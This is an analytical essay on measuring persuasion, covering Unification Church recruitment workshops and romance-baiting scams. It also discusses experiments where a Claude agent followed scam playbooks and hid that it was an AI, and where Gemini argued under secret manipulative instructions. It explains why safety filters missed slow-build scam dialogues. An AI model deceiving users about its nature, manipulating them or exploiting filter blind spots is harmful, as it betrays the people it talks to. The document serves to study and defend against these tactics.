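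To measure the effect of pushing, researchers could wait until a user first refuses a low-stakes request, then randomly assign the system either to accept the refusal or to carry on as it normally would. Randomizing after the refusal matters because people who refuse are likely to differ from people who agree immediately. The researchers would compare how many users in each group eventually agree, and ask them a few days later whether they are glad they did. If the test recorded only the final answer, a user who gave in at the third request would look the same as one who had wanted to agree all along.

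## The Unification Church's recruitment workshops

The Unification Church is a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954. Its followers regard him as the Messiah, and outsiders came to call them Moonies. In the 1970s the Church recruited young adults in North America and Europe through a series of residential workshops, each usually longer than the last. The Church allowed a sociologist to follow more than a thousand workshop guests, most of whom never joined. Few organised persuaders have had their failures counted in this way; seduction coaches, for example, collect stories of success.

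### From a bus stop to membership

In January 1979, two men started talking to David Molko at a bus stop in San Francisco. He was 27, had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination and was unsure what to do next. He later sued the Church, and the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) recounts what happened after that meeting. The judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to him, so the account leans towards his side. But the Church conceded, for the purposes of the hearing, that its members had knowingly misled him about who they were.

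The men said they belonged to an "international community" of socially conscious people, and invited Molko to dinner that evening. He asked if they had a religious connection, and they said no. At dinner, members kept him in constant conversation and away from the other guests. They showed slides of a farm at Boonville, a few hours north, and told him a van would leave for it in a few minutes. He said he had no belongings with him and would prefer to think about it. They promised to provide everything he needed. He agreed, signed a form, and 15 minutes later he was in the van.

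At Boonville a member went with him everywhere, even to the bathroom. Exercise, lectures, group discussions, testimonials and singing filled the day. The lectures ran in a two-day cycle, and on the third day the lecturers began repeating them word for word.

On the second day Molko said he wanted to go back to San Francisco. Members told him he was free to take a bus at three in the morning, but urged him to stay for the important information still to come. He stayed. On Friday he again asked to leave, and they talked him into a few more days at Camp K, another of the group's retreats. No member told him that the group was part of the Unification Church until his twelfth day. Molko was angry. Members explained that people who had heard bad stories about the Church tended not to listen if they knew its name beforehand, and he agreed to stay and work out his confusion.

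He then spent five to seven weeks in "advanced training" at Camp K. His parents flew in from Florida and stayed for a week, but saw him for only a few hours, always with Church members present. By then the Church had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. In early April two leaders asked him for money, and he gave $6,000. He became a formal member around the same time.

The requests escalated from a dinner to a short trip, then to several weeks and a large gift. Each time Molko agreed, the next request became more awkward to refuse. He could have walked out of the dinner, but to leave Boonville he would have had to catch a bus in the middle of the night. Isolation began with practical arrangements, such as who sat next to him and where he slept, and only later extended to what he believed about his parents. The late disclosure resembles a low-ball sale, because he learned the most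 important term after he had agreed several times.

Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, met Church members at a San Francisco bus station five months after Molko did. She told them she did not want to get involved with a religious group, and they replied that their members "all came from different religious backgrounds". At Boonville she asked a camp director whether they were Moonies, and he said no. About two weeks later she asked the two members who had recruited her, and they also said no. They told her the truth 22 days after meeting her.

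Other recruits describe a similar approach. *Where Have All the Moonies Gone?*, published in First Things, recounts how two strangers in San Francisco invited its author, then a shy 23-year-old, to a free dinner in 1976. His hosts did not mention the Church or Moon when they asked him to spend a weekend on the farm. The New York Review of Books tells of Chris Edwards, who could phone home only with a member listening in and was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner.

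Northern California was not typical of the whole Church, though. In *I'll never forget those sisters … they saved me*, Bill Selig, who joined in Virginia in 1975, recalls asking to move into a Church centre after a seven-day workshop. The director looked blank because nobody had ever asked him that before. Even in San Francisco, the Church later changed its practice. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti reports that when she walked into its centre there under an assumed identity, the first thing she heard was that this was the Unification Church.

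### Affection before belief

The first detailed study of how people joined dates from the Church's early years in America, when it had a few dozen followers at most. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, disguised the Church as the "Divine Precepts", based in "Bay City". They observed it from early 1962 to mid-1963 and had full information on 15 of its 21 converts. From these cases they concluded that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a fully committed member.

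Four of the conditions concern the person's life before or around the time of meeting the group. The future convert had long felt acute tension, tended to see problems in religious terms, was already searching for a new faith and had reached a turning point, such as a move to a new city or a failed examination. Molko, who had finished law school with no clear plan, and Leal, who was thinking of changing colleges, both fit the last condition.

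The other three conditions depend on relationships. The newcomer formed a bond of affection with at least one member, had no outside attachments strong enough to hold him or her back, and then spent time with committed members every day. The bond often came before belief, and Lofland and Stark described conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One convert, a graduate student, turned his life over to the group's leader but for some weeks could not reconcile her teaching with his intellect.

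The case of a newly married student shows that an attachment outside the group could draw a recruit away. He had grown close to two members and begun to accept the teaching, but his wife was uncomfortable at the group's gatherings. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true and didn't lose the last of his belief until months later.

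Another recruit believed in the teaching, but only lukewarmly while she lived in her own apartment. Members pressed her for about 11 months to move into their shared house. Within two months of moving in she was wholly dedicated, and she later went to Germany as a missionary. Members knew how much living together mattered, and they gave the highest priority to getting people who merely agreed with them or were interested to move in.

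The model fits every convert on whom Lofland and Stark had full information, but they built it from those same converts, so the fit doesn't test it. They also met people who satisfied some of the conditions and never joined, but a proper test would apply the model to new people before anyone knew whether they would join. Lofland did not intend the model for general use, according to an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Edward Breschel. Breschel also identifies the disguised group as the Unification Church.

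Lofland looked at the movement again about a decade later, when it had the staff and property to recruit on a much larger scale. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977) he divided the process into five phases: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. Molko's bus stop, dinner and farm correspond to the first three. Lofland also criticised his earlier model for neglecting what converts do to change themselves.

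Galanti spent a weekend at Camp K looking for hunger and lack of sleep, the methods she associated with brainwashing, and found neither. Members fed her three meals and two snacks a day and let her get up when she liked. She thought the lectures were pitched at eight-year-olds, and her beliefs did not change, but she had a wonderful time. Members praised a silly dance she had made up in about five minutes, and one told her how open she was. Galanti recognised this as "love bombing", the nickname for the Church's habit of showering guests with attention, but it still made her feel good.

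A former member picked the researcher up at the end of the weekend. She told him she had enjoyed herself and asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. She had read about the long hours of fundraising and the divided families, but none of it seemed important any more. A questionnaire about Church doctrine would have recorded no effect on her, even though she had come to like the members and had a weaker sense of the reasons to stay away. Those changes could have led a less wary guest to accept the next invitation. This is one researcher's account of three days, so it can't show how often guests felt the same.

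### How many guests stayed

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, began her research after the Church offered her access. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, from which she randomly chose people to interview. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in Church centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave out questionnaires. British Religion in Numbers, a data archive, lists responses from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. She published the research in her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

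In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls following more than a thousand people who had accepted an invitation to a residential workshop in or near London during 1979. About 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10 per cent of people who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

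Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, published a similar study in 1980 that followed 104 guests through a weekend workshop and the longer ones after it. Seventy-four left after the weekend, when guests first had to choose between going home and staying on. Another 21 dropped out during the longer workshops, and nine joined. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers.

So out of 1,000 guests at a London weekend, about 100 would join and 40 would still be full-time members two years later. Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who were never invited. That matters less than usual for this outcome, because hardly anyone became a full-time member without meeting the Church. Barker put the number of members in all of Britain at under 150. Presumably almost none of the 40 would have become members if they had never met the Church.

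The figures can't show which part of the experience led guests to join. Some may have found the doctrine convincing, while others may have stayed for the company or because leaving was awkward. To separate these influences, researchers would have needed to compare these workshops with others that gave the same lectures but let guests go home every night and talk to their friends.

An average would also have hidden the result. Suppose that each of the 40 long-term members works 60 hours a week for the Church and the other 960 guests do no work for it. The average is then 2.4 hours a week per guest, which suggests a small commitment from everyone, although most guests have lost a weekend and a few have given up their careers. A test of persuasion that reports only the average shift in opinion could hide the same pattern, and with 50 participants it would include only about two people who changed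 that much. Reporting the whole range of outcomes and following up the people who changed most would make the pattern easier to see.

### The dispute over thought reform

Barker's figures became evidence in an argument over whether the Church brainwashed its members. Those who believed it did drew on the work of the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who had studied political indoctrination in China. He described eight conditions of what he called thought reform, including control of a person's surroundings and communication, confession, a demand for purity and a special vocabulary. The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to new religious movements. Steven Hassan, a former Moonie, became a counsellor and writer on what he and others call undue influence.

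Most sociologists of religion rejected the idea that mind control explained membership. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, argued that it could hardly do so when nine guests in ten did not join and most joiners soon left. She also reported that psychological tests gave little support to the popular theory that joiners were unusually weak or disturbed. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* goes further and treats recruits as active agents who negotiate with a group and may change it.

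Some sociologists also asked who benefited from the accusation of mind control. Robbins points out in *Constructing cultist mind control* that close-knit movements upset converts' relatives by acting as substitute families, and drew young people away from established churches. Relatives and churches both had reason to prefer an explanation in which the convert had not really chosen to join. Their claims should be examined carefully for this reason, but possible bias does not make them false.

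The retention figures are strong evidence against the most extreme claim, that the workshops were irresistible. In the 1970s, some parents who heard this claim paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the Church. If most members were going to leave within two years anyway, the kidnappings were often unnecessary as well as illegal. According to Barker, many of the people deprogrammers seized went back to their movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

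The figures are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed. A drug that helps only 4 per cent of patients may still be why those patients recovered, and a tactic that fails on most guests may still overwhelm a few. Leaving after 18 months also does not prove that a person joined freely. Barker thought that neither complete outside control nor completely free choice was likely to explain membership, and she set out to find which combination of influences did. The sociologist Stephen Kent has suggested that brainwashing is used to retain members rather than to recruit them. If he is right, the number of guests who left after a weekend is weak evidence about whether the church brainwashed its members.

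Supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been through deprogramming, while Barker lived among current members and tracked guests from the start. Tracking guests from the start gives a better estimate of how many people a method affects, but former members can describe pressures they did not recognise, or would not have admitted, while they belonged.

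### What the California court decided

Molko and Leal left the Church after deprogrammers hired by their parents abducted them. They sued the Church for fraud, among other things. To prove fraud, they had to show they had justifiably relied on a false statement. The Church replied that both knew its real name before they formally joined, so any deception had been corrected by then. Molko and Leal answered that by the time they learned the truth, weeks of indoctrination had left them unable to decide against joining. Singer and a psychiatrist, Samuel Benson, examined them both and supported this claim.

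The lower courts ruled for the Church without a trial. The Supreme Court of California partly reversed them in October 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported the vote as 6 to 1. The justices allowed the claims for fraud and emotional distress to go to trial, along with Molko's attempt to recover his $6,000. They reasoned that whether brainwashing exists was a question of fact for a trial, because experts disagreed about it.

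The American constitution protects religious belief absolutely but religious conduct only in part, and the majority treated the deception as conduct. They contrasted a novice who enters a monastery knowing what to expect with a person who enters an intensive programme without knowing what it is. Leal's claim of false imprisonment failed. She admitted that nobody had physically stopped her from leaving, and said she had stayed because she came to believe her family would otherwise be damned. The court held that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

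Dissenting in part in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, Justice Carl Anderson argued that indoctrination by persuasion is lawful if nobody uses force. He also agreed with the trial judge that Molko and Leal had joined because the Church met their personal needs, not because of what recruiters first told them. The majority saw no contradiction there, since a group can meet the needs of someone who would have avoided it under its real name.

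The disagreement is about timing. If the recruiters had told Molko everything on the first evening, he would have missed only a dinner by leaving. By the twelfth day, when they did tell him, he also had to weigh new friendships and his doubts about his future. Anyone who checks only whether a person eventually learned the truth will treat the two cases as the same. Recording what the person had already agreed to before learning it is more informative.

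### Asking former members about control

Psychologists have also tried to measure control with questionnaires. William Chambers, Michael Langone and colleagues published the best known, the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, in 1994. Respondents rate how well each of 28 statements describes their group, on a scale from one to five. The statements cover, for example, whether members must give up personal and career goals to work for the group, and whether they believe that leaving would bring death or damnation. The researchers developed the scale from the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer alike, to sort the statements into four sets: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency.

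Some of the statements cover things a former member cannot know. One is about whether the group uses mind control without its members' conscious consent, which Singer and Barker disagreed about. A person can report that she stopped phoning her sister, but she is in a poor position to judge whether somebody controlled her mind. In 2017, Omar Saldaña and colleagues published a later questionnaire, the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale, which concentrates on what happened to the respondent personally.

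Both scales depend on memory and on who agrees to answer. Barker reports that deprogrammed former members condemned their movements considerably more than those who left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to do so, or families may have hired deprogrammers in the worst cases. She also notes that people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. Current members are no more reliable, because they have their own reasons to present the group well. Samples can also be lopsided. In a survey by Flo Conway and colleagues of former members of 48 groups, 44 per cent had belonged to the Unification Church.

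A high score can therefore identify a group that deserves a closer look, but it can't show how common abuse is among everyone who joined or whether a particular tactic caused it. To find that out, researchers would have to question people before they join and repeat the same questions over time.

This approach works well for isolation because other people can see when someone is isolated. Molko's parents could have said how often he phoned before and after January 1979, and whether they ever managed to speak to him alone. He could have named the people he would consult before giving away $6,000. If he had once named his parents and old friends but later named only Church members, he would have been isolated, even if his other opinions had not changed. The same questions would suit chatbot users, whether or not some critics are right to compare chatbots to cult leaders.

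A shrinking list does not prove manipulation, because people also lose touch with their parents when they travel, move away for work or fall in love. Molko was already far from home, visiting San Francisco, when he encountered the Church. Researchers would need to compare recruits with people of the same age who were also far from home, and ask both groups whether anyone had discouraged them from keeping in touch.

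## Romance-baiting scams and the week-long test built from their playbooks

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The scam is also called "pig butchering", after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter, though some people avoid the term because it insults the victims. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Unlike a sales visit or a church workshop, the scam happens mostly over text messages, so researchers can give an AI system the scammer's job and see how well it does.

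For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. They then ran a week-long experiment with an AI agent that followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks, and tested whether commercial safety filters would detect such conversations.

### Inside the compounds

The researchers divide the process the insiders described into three stages, called hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers and find out their age, job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience. The team uses the answers to decide whom to pursue, and drops people who have little money, seldom reply, stay doubtful or don't warm to the worker.

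Because of this screening, a syndicate's success with its remaining targets, like a recruiter's success with dinner guests, is weak evidence of how persuasive its methods are. The initial pool can be huge. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, targeted some 50,000 people in a month, according to records he smuggled out.

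Workers also move the conversation to private messaging. A man trafficked to Cambodia told the researchers that his team shifted people from a closely regulated app to a less regulated one, and then to encrypted apps. The team persuaded people to delete their dating apps, supposedly as a sign of a serious relationship but in fact because the scammers' dating accounts were about to change. Once the target leaves the dating app, its moderators can't see the conversation and the target can't meet other people there, which is a mild form of isolation.

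The second stage is a long stretch of friendly or romantic conversation. The playbook's themes include tailored flattery, tragic backstories, signs of wealth and plans for a shared future. Workers also turn expressions of concern into small instructions, such as when to eat or go to bed, so that the target gets used to doing what they ask. Following these instructions takes almost no effort, like answering the easy questions at the start of a sales script. The interviews show that syndicates use this tactic, but not that it makes anyone more likely to invest.

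Senior staff usually take over for the final stage, a handover that 127 of the 145 insiders described. The victim sees small gains at first and then faces demands for larger sums. One victim recalled refusing for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort, then asked for help managing his own account. He said the victim could decide how much to invest and that earning a little was fine. After that he began talking about moving to the same city and building a life together.

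The scammer escalated in both senses, because the requests and the intimacy grew together. The scammer also responded to refusal differently from the dating coach Ice White, who tells men to press a hesitant woman until she agrees. An observer who counted only repeated requests after a refusal could have mistaken the scammer's patience for respect.

About 87 per cent of the workforce handles the first two stages, which are repetitive, scripted and carried out in text.

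### ChatGPT alongside forced labour

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in more detail in late 2024. All 34 insiders they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish the tone of messages, translate, and draft replies from a target's chat history. One worker who spoke no English relied on it completely. Compounds also used face-swapping software for short video calls, and some had begun to automate the opening greetings, but no insider described an AI system running a whole scam.

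The insiders named cost as the main obstacle, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Syndicates also demand ransoms for the workers' release, and one family paid $40,000. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), which tested AI agents in a synthetic online environment, found instead that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Both findings may be right if AI prices have fallen since the interviews, or if a worker whose family pays a ransom costs the syndicate less than ordinary labour. The paper also found that the safety features of the most advanced models resisted this use, while very small models weren't capable enough to run a scam alone.

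### Seven days with two strangers

The experiment ran in early 2025 and covered only the second stage of the scam. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks, and used four of them in a pilot. The other 32 enrolled in the main study, but ten withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and eight men living in 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

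The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. Participants didn't know that one partner was human and the other was an AI agent. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. It kept summaries of earlier days and could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. It followed the researchers' instructions to conceal that it was an AI, even from participants who asked.

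Both partners followed an agenda based on playbooks and on chats between scammers and victims, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. The AI moved from food and hobbies to more personal subjects, and on the fourth day it pretended to be ill. On the fifth day, it mentioned an app it was supposedly helping a friend improve. On the seventh, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

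Afterwards the participants rated each partner on five-point scales. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the AI averaged 3.78 for overall trust and the human 3.31. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least this large if the participants had trusted both partners equally.

| What the questions covered | p-value |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
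| A sense of connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability, such as keeping promises | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversations with the partner | 0.085 |
| Overall trust, averaged across the scales | 0.007 |

All five differences favoured the AI, and three had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing five measures makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. Under a simple, strict correction that divides the threshold by five, to 0.01, only the differences in emotional trust and overall trust remain significant.

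The participants also wrote far more to the AI than to the human, sending it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, according to Gressel and colleagues. One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive". Some of the gap in messages may reflect how often each partner wrote, since the agent could start a new exchange whenever a chat lapsed.

In the final test, 46 per cent of participants installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18 per cent installed the one that the human recommended. Four people out of 22 is 18 per cent, but no whole number of people out of 22 rounds directly to 46 per cent. The closest is ten, which is 45.45 per cent, so most likely ten people installed the AI's app and someone rounded the figure to 45.5 and then to 46.

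Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but it is fragile because only ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the evidence comes from people who installed one app and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. An exact test then gives a p-value of about 0.03. If just one of the four refused the AI's app, the p-value rises to 0.07.

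### Other explanations for the gap

The two requests also differed. The AI asked participants to try a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on, and the human recommended a puzzle game. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests might have made participants suspicious. But participants could do the AI a favour by trying its app, and the human's recommendation gave them no such reason to agree. Some people may also have had more use for a productivity app. The researchers could have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which partner made which request.

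The human partners were beginners. Gressel and colleagues recruited them from the university and gave them six hours of training, though Greenberg describes the human as an expert in romance scams. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, under forced labour, a desperate motive to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that an AI outperformed briefly trained people, and a professional might have matched it.

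Withdrawals may also have affected the results. The researchers say in one place that the ten people left for reasons unrelated to the study, and in another that they left because of time commitments or interest. If some left because their partners bored them, those who stayed would be unusually fond of at least one partner. Counting everyone who enrolled, and treating those who left as not installing anything, reduces the AI's success rate from about 45 to 31 per cent and the human's from 18 to 13.

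The participants also knew that they were in a university study, and each partner introduced themselves as part of the study team. That made installing an unfamiliar app much safer than sending savings to a stranger. Gressel and colleagues accept that the result doesn't predict financial losses. They argue that a real scam might succeed more easily, because the participants were probably more digitally literate than typical victims. It is plausible that typical victims would be worse at detecting an AI, but installing an app still isn't comparable to investing money.

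The finding that the AI went largely undetected is stronger because it doesn't depend on a small difference between partners. Only one participant worked out unaided that one of the partners was an AI. Once told this, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people who know there is an AI can reinterpret oddities they had previously excused. Before being told, participants had little reason to look for such clues.

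### Trust, one request and no friends to ask

The experiment passes much of the coverage test for trust. It gave trust a week to develop, then measured how much participants said they trusted their partner and whether they did what the partner wanted. Few tests of persuasion last long enough to do this. But the experiment only compared an AI with a human, so it doesn't show whether the playbook made either of them more persuasive.

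Gressel and colleagues compare participants' trust in each partner with their general trust in other people, and suggest that the human partner's higher score shows the playbook was partly effective. But the general questions were about strangers, salespeople and people at large. Most people would probably trust someone they had chatted with for a week more than a typical salesperson, whatever they had talked about.

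The same problem affects the escalation of intimacy. The researchers wrote an agenda that became more personal over the week, but to measure the effect of this, they would have needed a second group whose AI partner talked for just as long but kept to light subjects before making the same request. The published results include trust scores, installations and shares of messages, but no count of the tactics in the transcripts, so they can't show which tactics the participants responded to.

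Requests could not escalate in the test because each partner made only one. In a real scam, a first small investment leads to a larger one. Nobody asked the ten or so people who installed the AI's app for anything afterwards, so the test can't show whether they would have agreed to something more demanding the next day, or whether the installation would have worked as a commitment. Participants had already spent a week talking with their partner, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that investment from the effect of liking the partner.

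Neither partner had instructions to distance participants from their friends, and the trust questionnaire didn't cover other relationships. However, the study's rules barred participants from discussing the experience with anyone until everybody had finished. This protected the experiment, since a sceptical friend might have guessed that one partner was an AI, but it also left participants who followed the rule without outside advice when deciding whether to install the app. The rule applied with both partners, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it may have raised both installation rates.

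A later study could let randomly chosen participants consult a friend before the final request. If they installed the app less often than the others, the difference would show how much a persuader gains when the target has nobody to ask. This would test the effect of isolation without having an AI damage anyone's friendships. Researchers could also ask participants how much time they spent with friends during the week, because the large share of messages sent to the AI shows only that it displaced the other assigned stranger.

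The experiment measures efficacy, meaning how well the tactics work when an AI uses them. The researchers chose the tactics and told the AI to use them, so the results don't show propensity, meaning whether a model would build trust this way on its own initiative. Researchers use separate benchmarks to study whether a model would agree to help scammers and other people who manipulate others.

### Why the filters missed the conversations

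Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers use to screen messages: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had a language model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days of the first two stages, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts reviewed 40 per cent of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated 250 dialogues each of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary conversation.

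The filters checked one message at a time, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered a warning. Llama Guard flagged 97.6 per cent of the tax scams and 75.6 per cent of the shopping scams, but only 2 per cent of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of the romance-baiting dialogues, and Google's flagged 1.6 per cent.

The researchers nevertheless report a detection rate of zero because they judged all of those warnings mistaken. In one case, OpenAI's filter labelled an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A model judge decided which warnings were correct, according to the *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026).

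The filters failed because the romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so almost every message was friendly or supportive. Tax scams contain threats and urgent demands for money, which a filter can recognise in a single message. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive or harmful language, and Llama Guard's categories don't include feigned affection. A filter sensitive enough to flag these dialogues would also flag messages between many honest couples.

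OpenAI's filter reacted to 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one of the ordinary ones, but teasing and flirtation could explain the difference just as well as fraud. A comparison with conversations between people who are honestly dating is needed to tell whether a filter detects scams or merely romance.

Anthropic told Greenberg that it has added fraud detection since the experiment, and that its later model Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably includes the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the weeks of friendly talk before it. A syndicate could use the AI for the friendly talk and have a person make the request.

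*The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) argues that detection has to follow behaviour over a longer period, for example rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. But reading more of the conversation may not be enough. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assembled 11,573 scam conversations from user-submitted reports and labelled the scammer's tactics and the victim's responses turn by turn. Even strong language models were only moderately successful at predicting the scammer's next move. Smaller models trained for the task did much better than general-purpose ones at predicting when a conversation was about to end.

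Examining a longer stretch of conversation also fails if the crucial message is sent elsewhere. When a senior scammer takes over on another account, the company whose model wrote the first three weeks of messages may never see the demand for money. Gressel and colleagues therefore also recommend that people check a new contact's identity through a separate channel. A friend or relative can also provide a check, if the victim is still talking to them.

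## Experiments in which people talk to a persuasive AI once

Most experiments on AI persuasion are much shorter than the week-long romance-baiting test and have far more participants. Typically, someone states an opinion, chats with a language model for about ten minutes, then states their opinion again. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect fairly small effects and compare several kinds of conversation. But participants rarely build up any history with the model, whereas recruiters and scammers rely on weeks of contact.

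### Google DeepMind's experiments on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported live facial recognition by the police in the policy experiments. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements.

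About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The instructions also listed manipulative tactics for half of these conversations, while for the other half they listed no tactics and prohibited deception and invented facts.

The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. The first three rows include only people who initially disagreed with the side that the model or the cards supported.

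| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

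The model had its clearest advantage over the cards in finance, the only subject in which it significantly affected what people did with their money. In policy, talking to the model raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34 per cent to about 40 per cent, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the model changed more minds than the cards did only when it had instructions to manipulate.

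On health, the model was compared with cards that looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. The same model might have seemed more persuasive against duller cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information supplied. The health result therefore doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

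Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their existing views less often than the others but agreed to more of the requests that followed. These figures combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country agree to requests in a survey, whether or not they talked to the model.

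### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a model judge check every response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative "cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group
- doubt about the user's environment, including the people and institutions that inform the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
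- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal. The lower figure is a better guide to the model's unprompted behaviour, but the model still had secret instructions to win someone over. In separate conversations with simulated users, cues appeared in 22.3 per cent of responses when the model had a goal, and in 1.9 per cent when the researchers asked it only to help the user decide.

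A rate per response can understate how often users encounter manipulation. If a random 8.8 per cent of responses contained cues, about 37 per cent of conversations with five responses would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

The judge was reliable only on clear cases. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on examples that outside experts had labelled, but it matched laypeople's labels on borderline responses only 57 per cent of the time. When experts labelled a few of the borderline responses, their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed even less with the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues count this in the judge's favour, but such low agreement also suggests that the categories are unclear. The researchers drew the borderline cases from responses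 that an earlier judge had flagged, so the results provide little evidence about any manipulation the judge missed.

Using more cues did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy experiments, it used cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes improved significantly. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those containing othering or doubt about the user's environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

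These associations don't show what any single cue does. Guilt may put people off, but the model may also use guilt when it is already failing to persuade them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign the model to use guilt or avoid it.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and results when 1,035 people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the six versions, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as selling something, or in the user's interest. The researchers scored the transcripts with several published methods for detecting manipulation. The scores for deceptive and manipulative tactics had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated with belief change, and the correlation was a weak 0.14.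 However, the main analysis counted movement in either direction, so a participant who moved away from the advice counted the same as one who moved toward it.

### Growing requests that the survey made

Participants in the Google DeepMind experiments did face increasingly demanding requests, in sequences that a sales trainer would recognise. In the policy experiments, they were asked whether they would sign a petition that matched the opinion they had just given. Those who agreed were asked to write a short statement of support, and participants were also invited to donate some of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they were told that their investment plan was locked, then invited to put real money into it.

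But these requests came in a survey after the chat had ended, and the people who had read cards received them too. A difference between the groups therefore shows how the conversation affected people's willingness to agree. It doesn't show whether the model would lead a user from a small request to a large one, because the model's task was to win an argument and didn't involve requesting anything. If the model had tried to get an early commitment anyway, none of the judge's eight cues would have covered it.

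Othering and doubt about the user's environment are both close to isolation. A model that claimed newspapers were lying about facial recognition, for example, would undermine the user's trust in an outside source. David Molko's recruiters went much further and taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. The scenarios contain no friend or relative, so the model had nobody close to the user to discredit.

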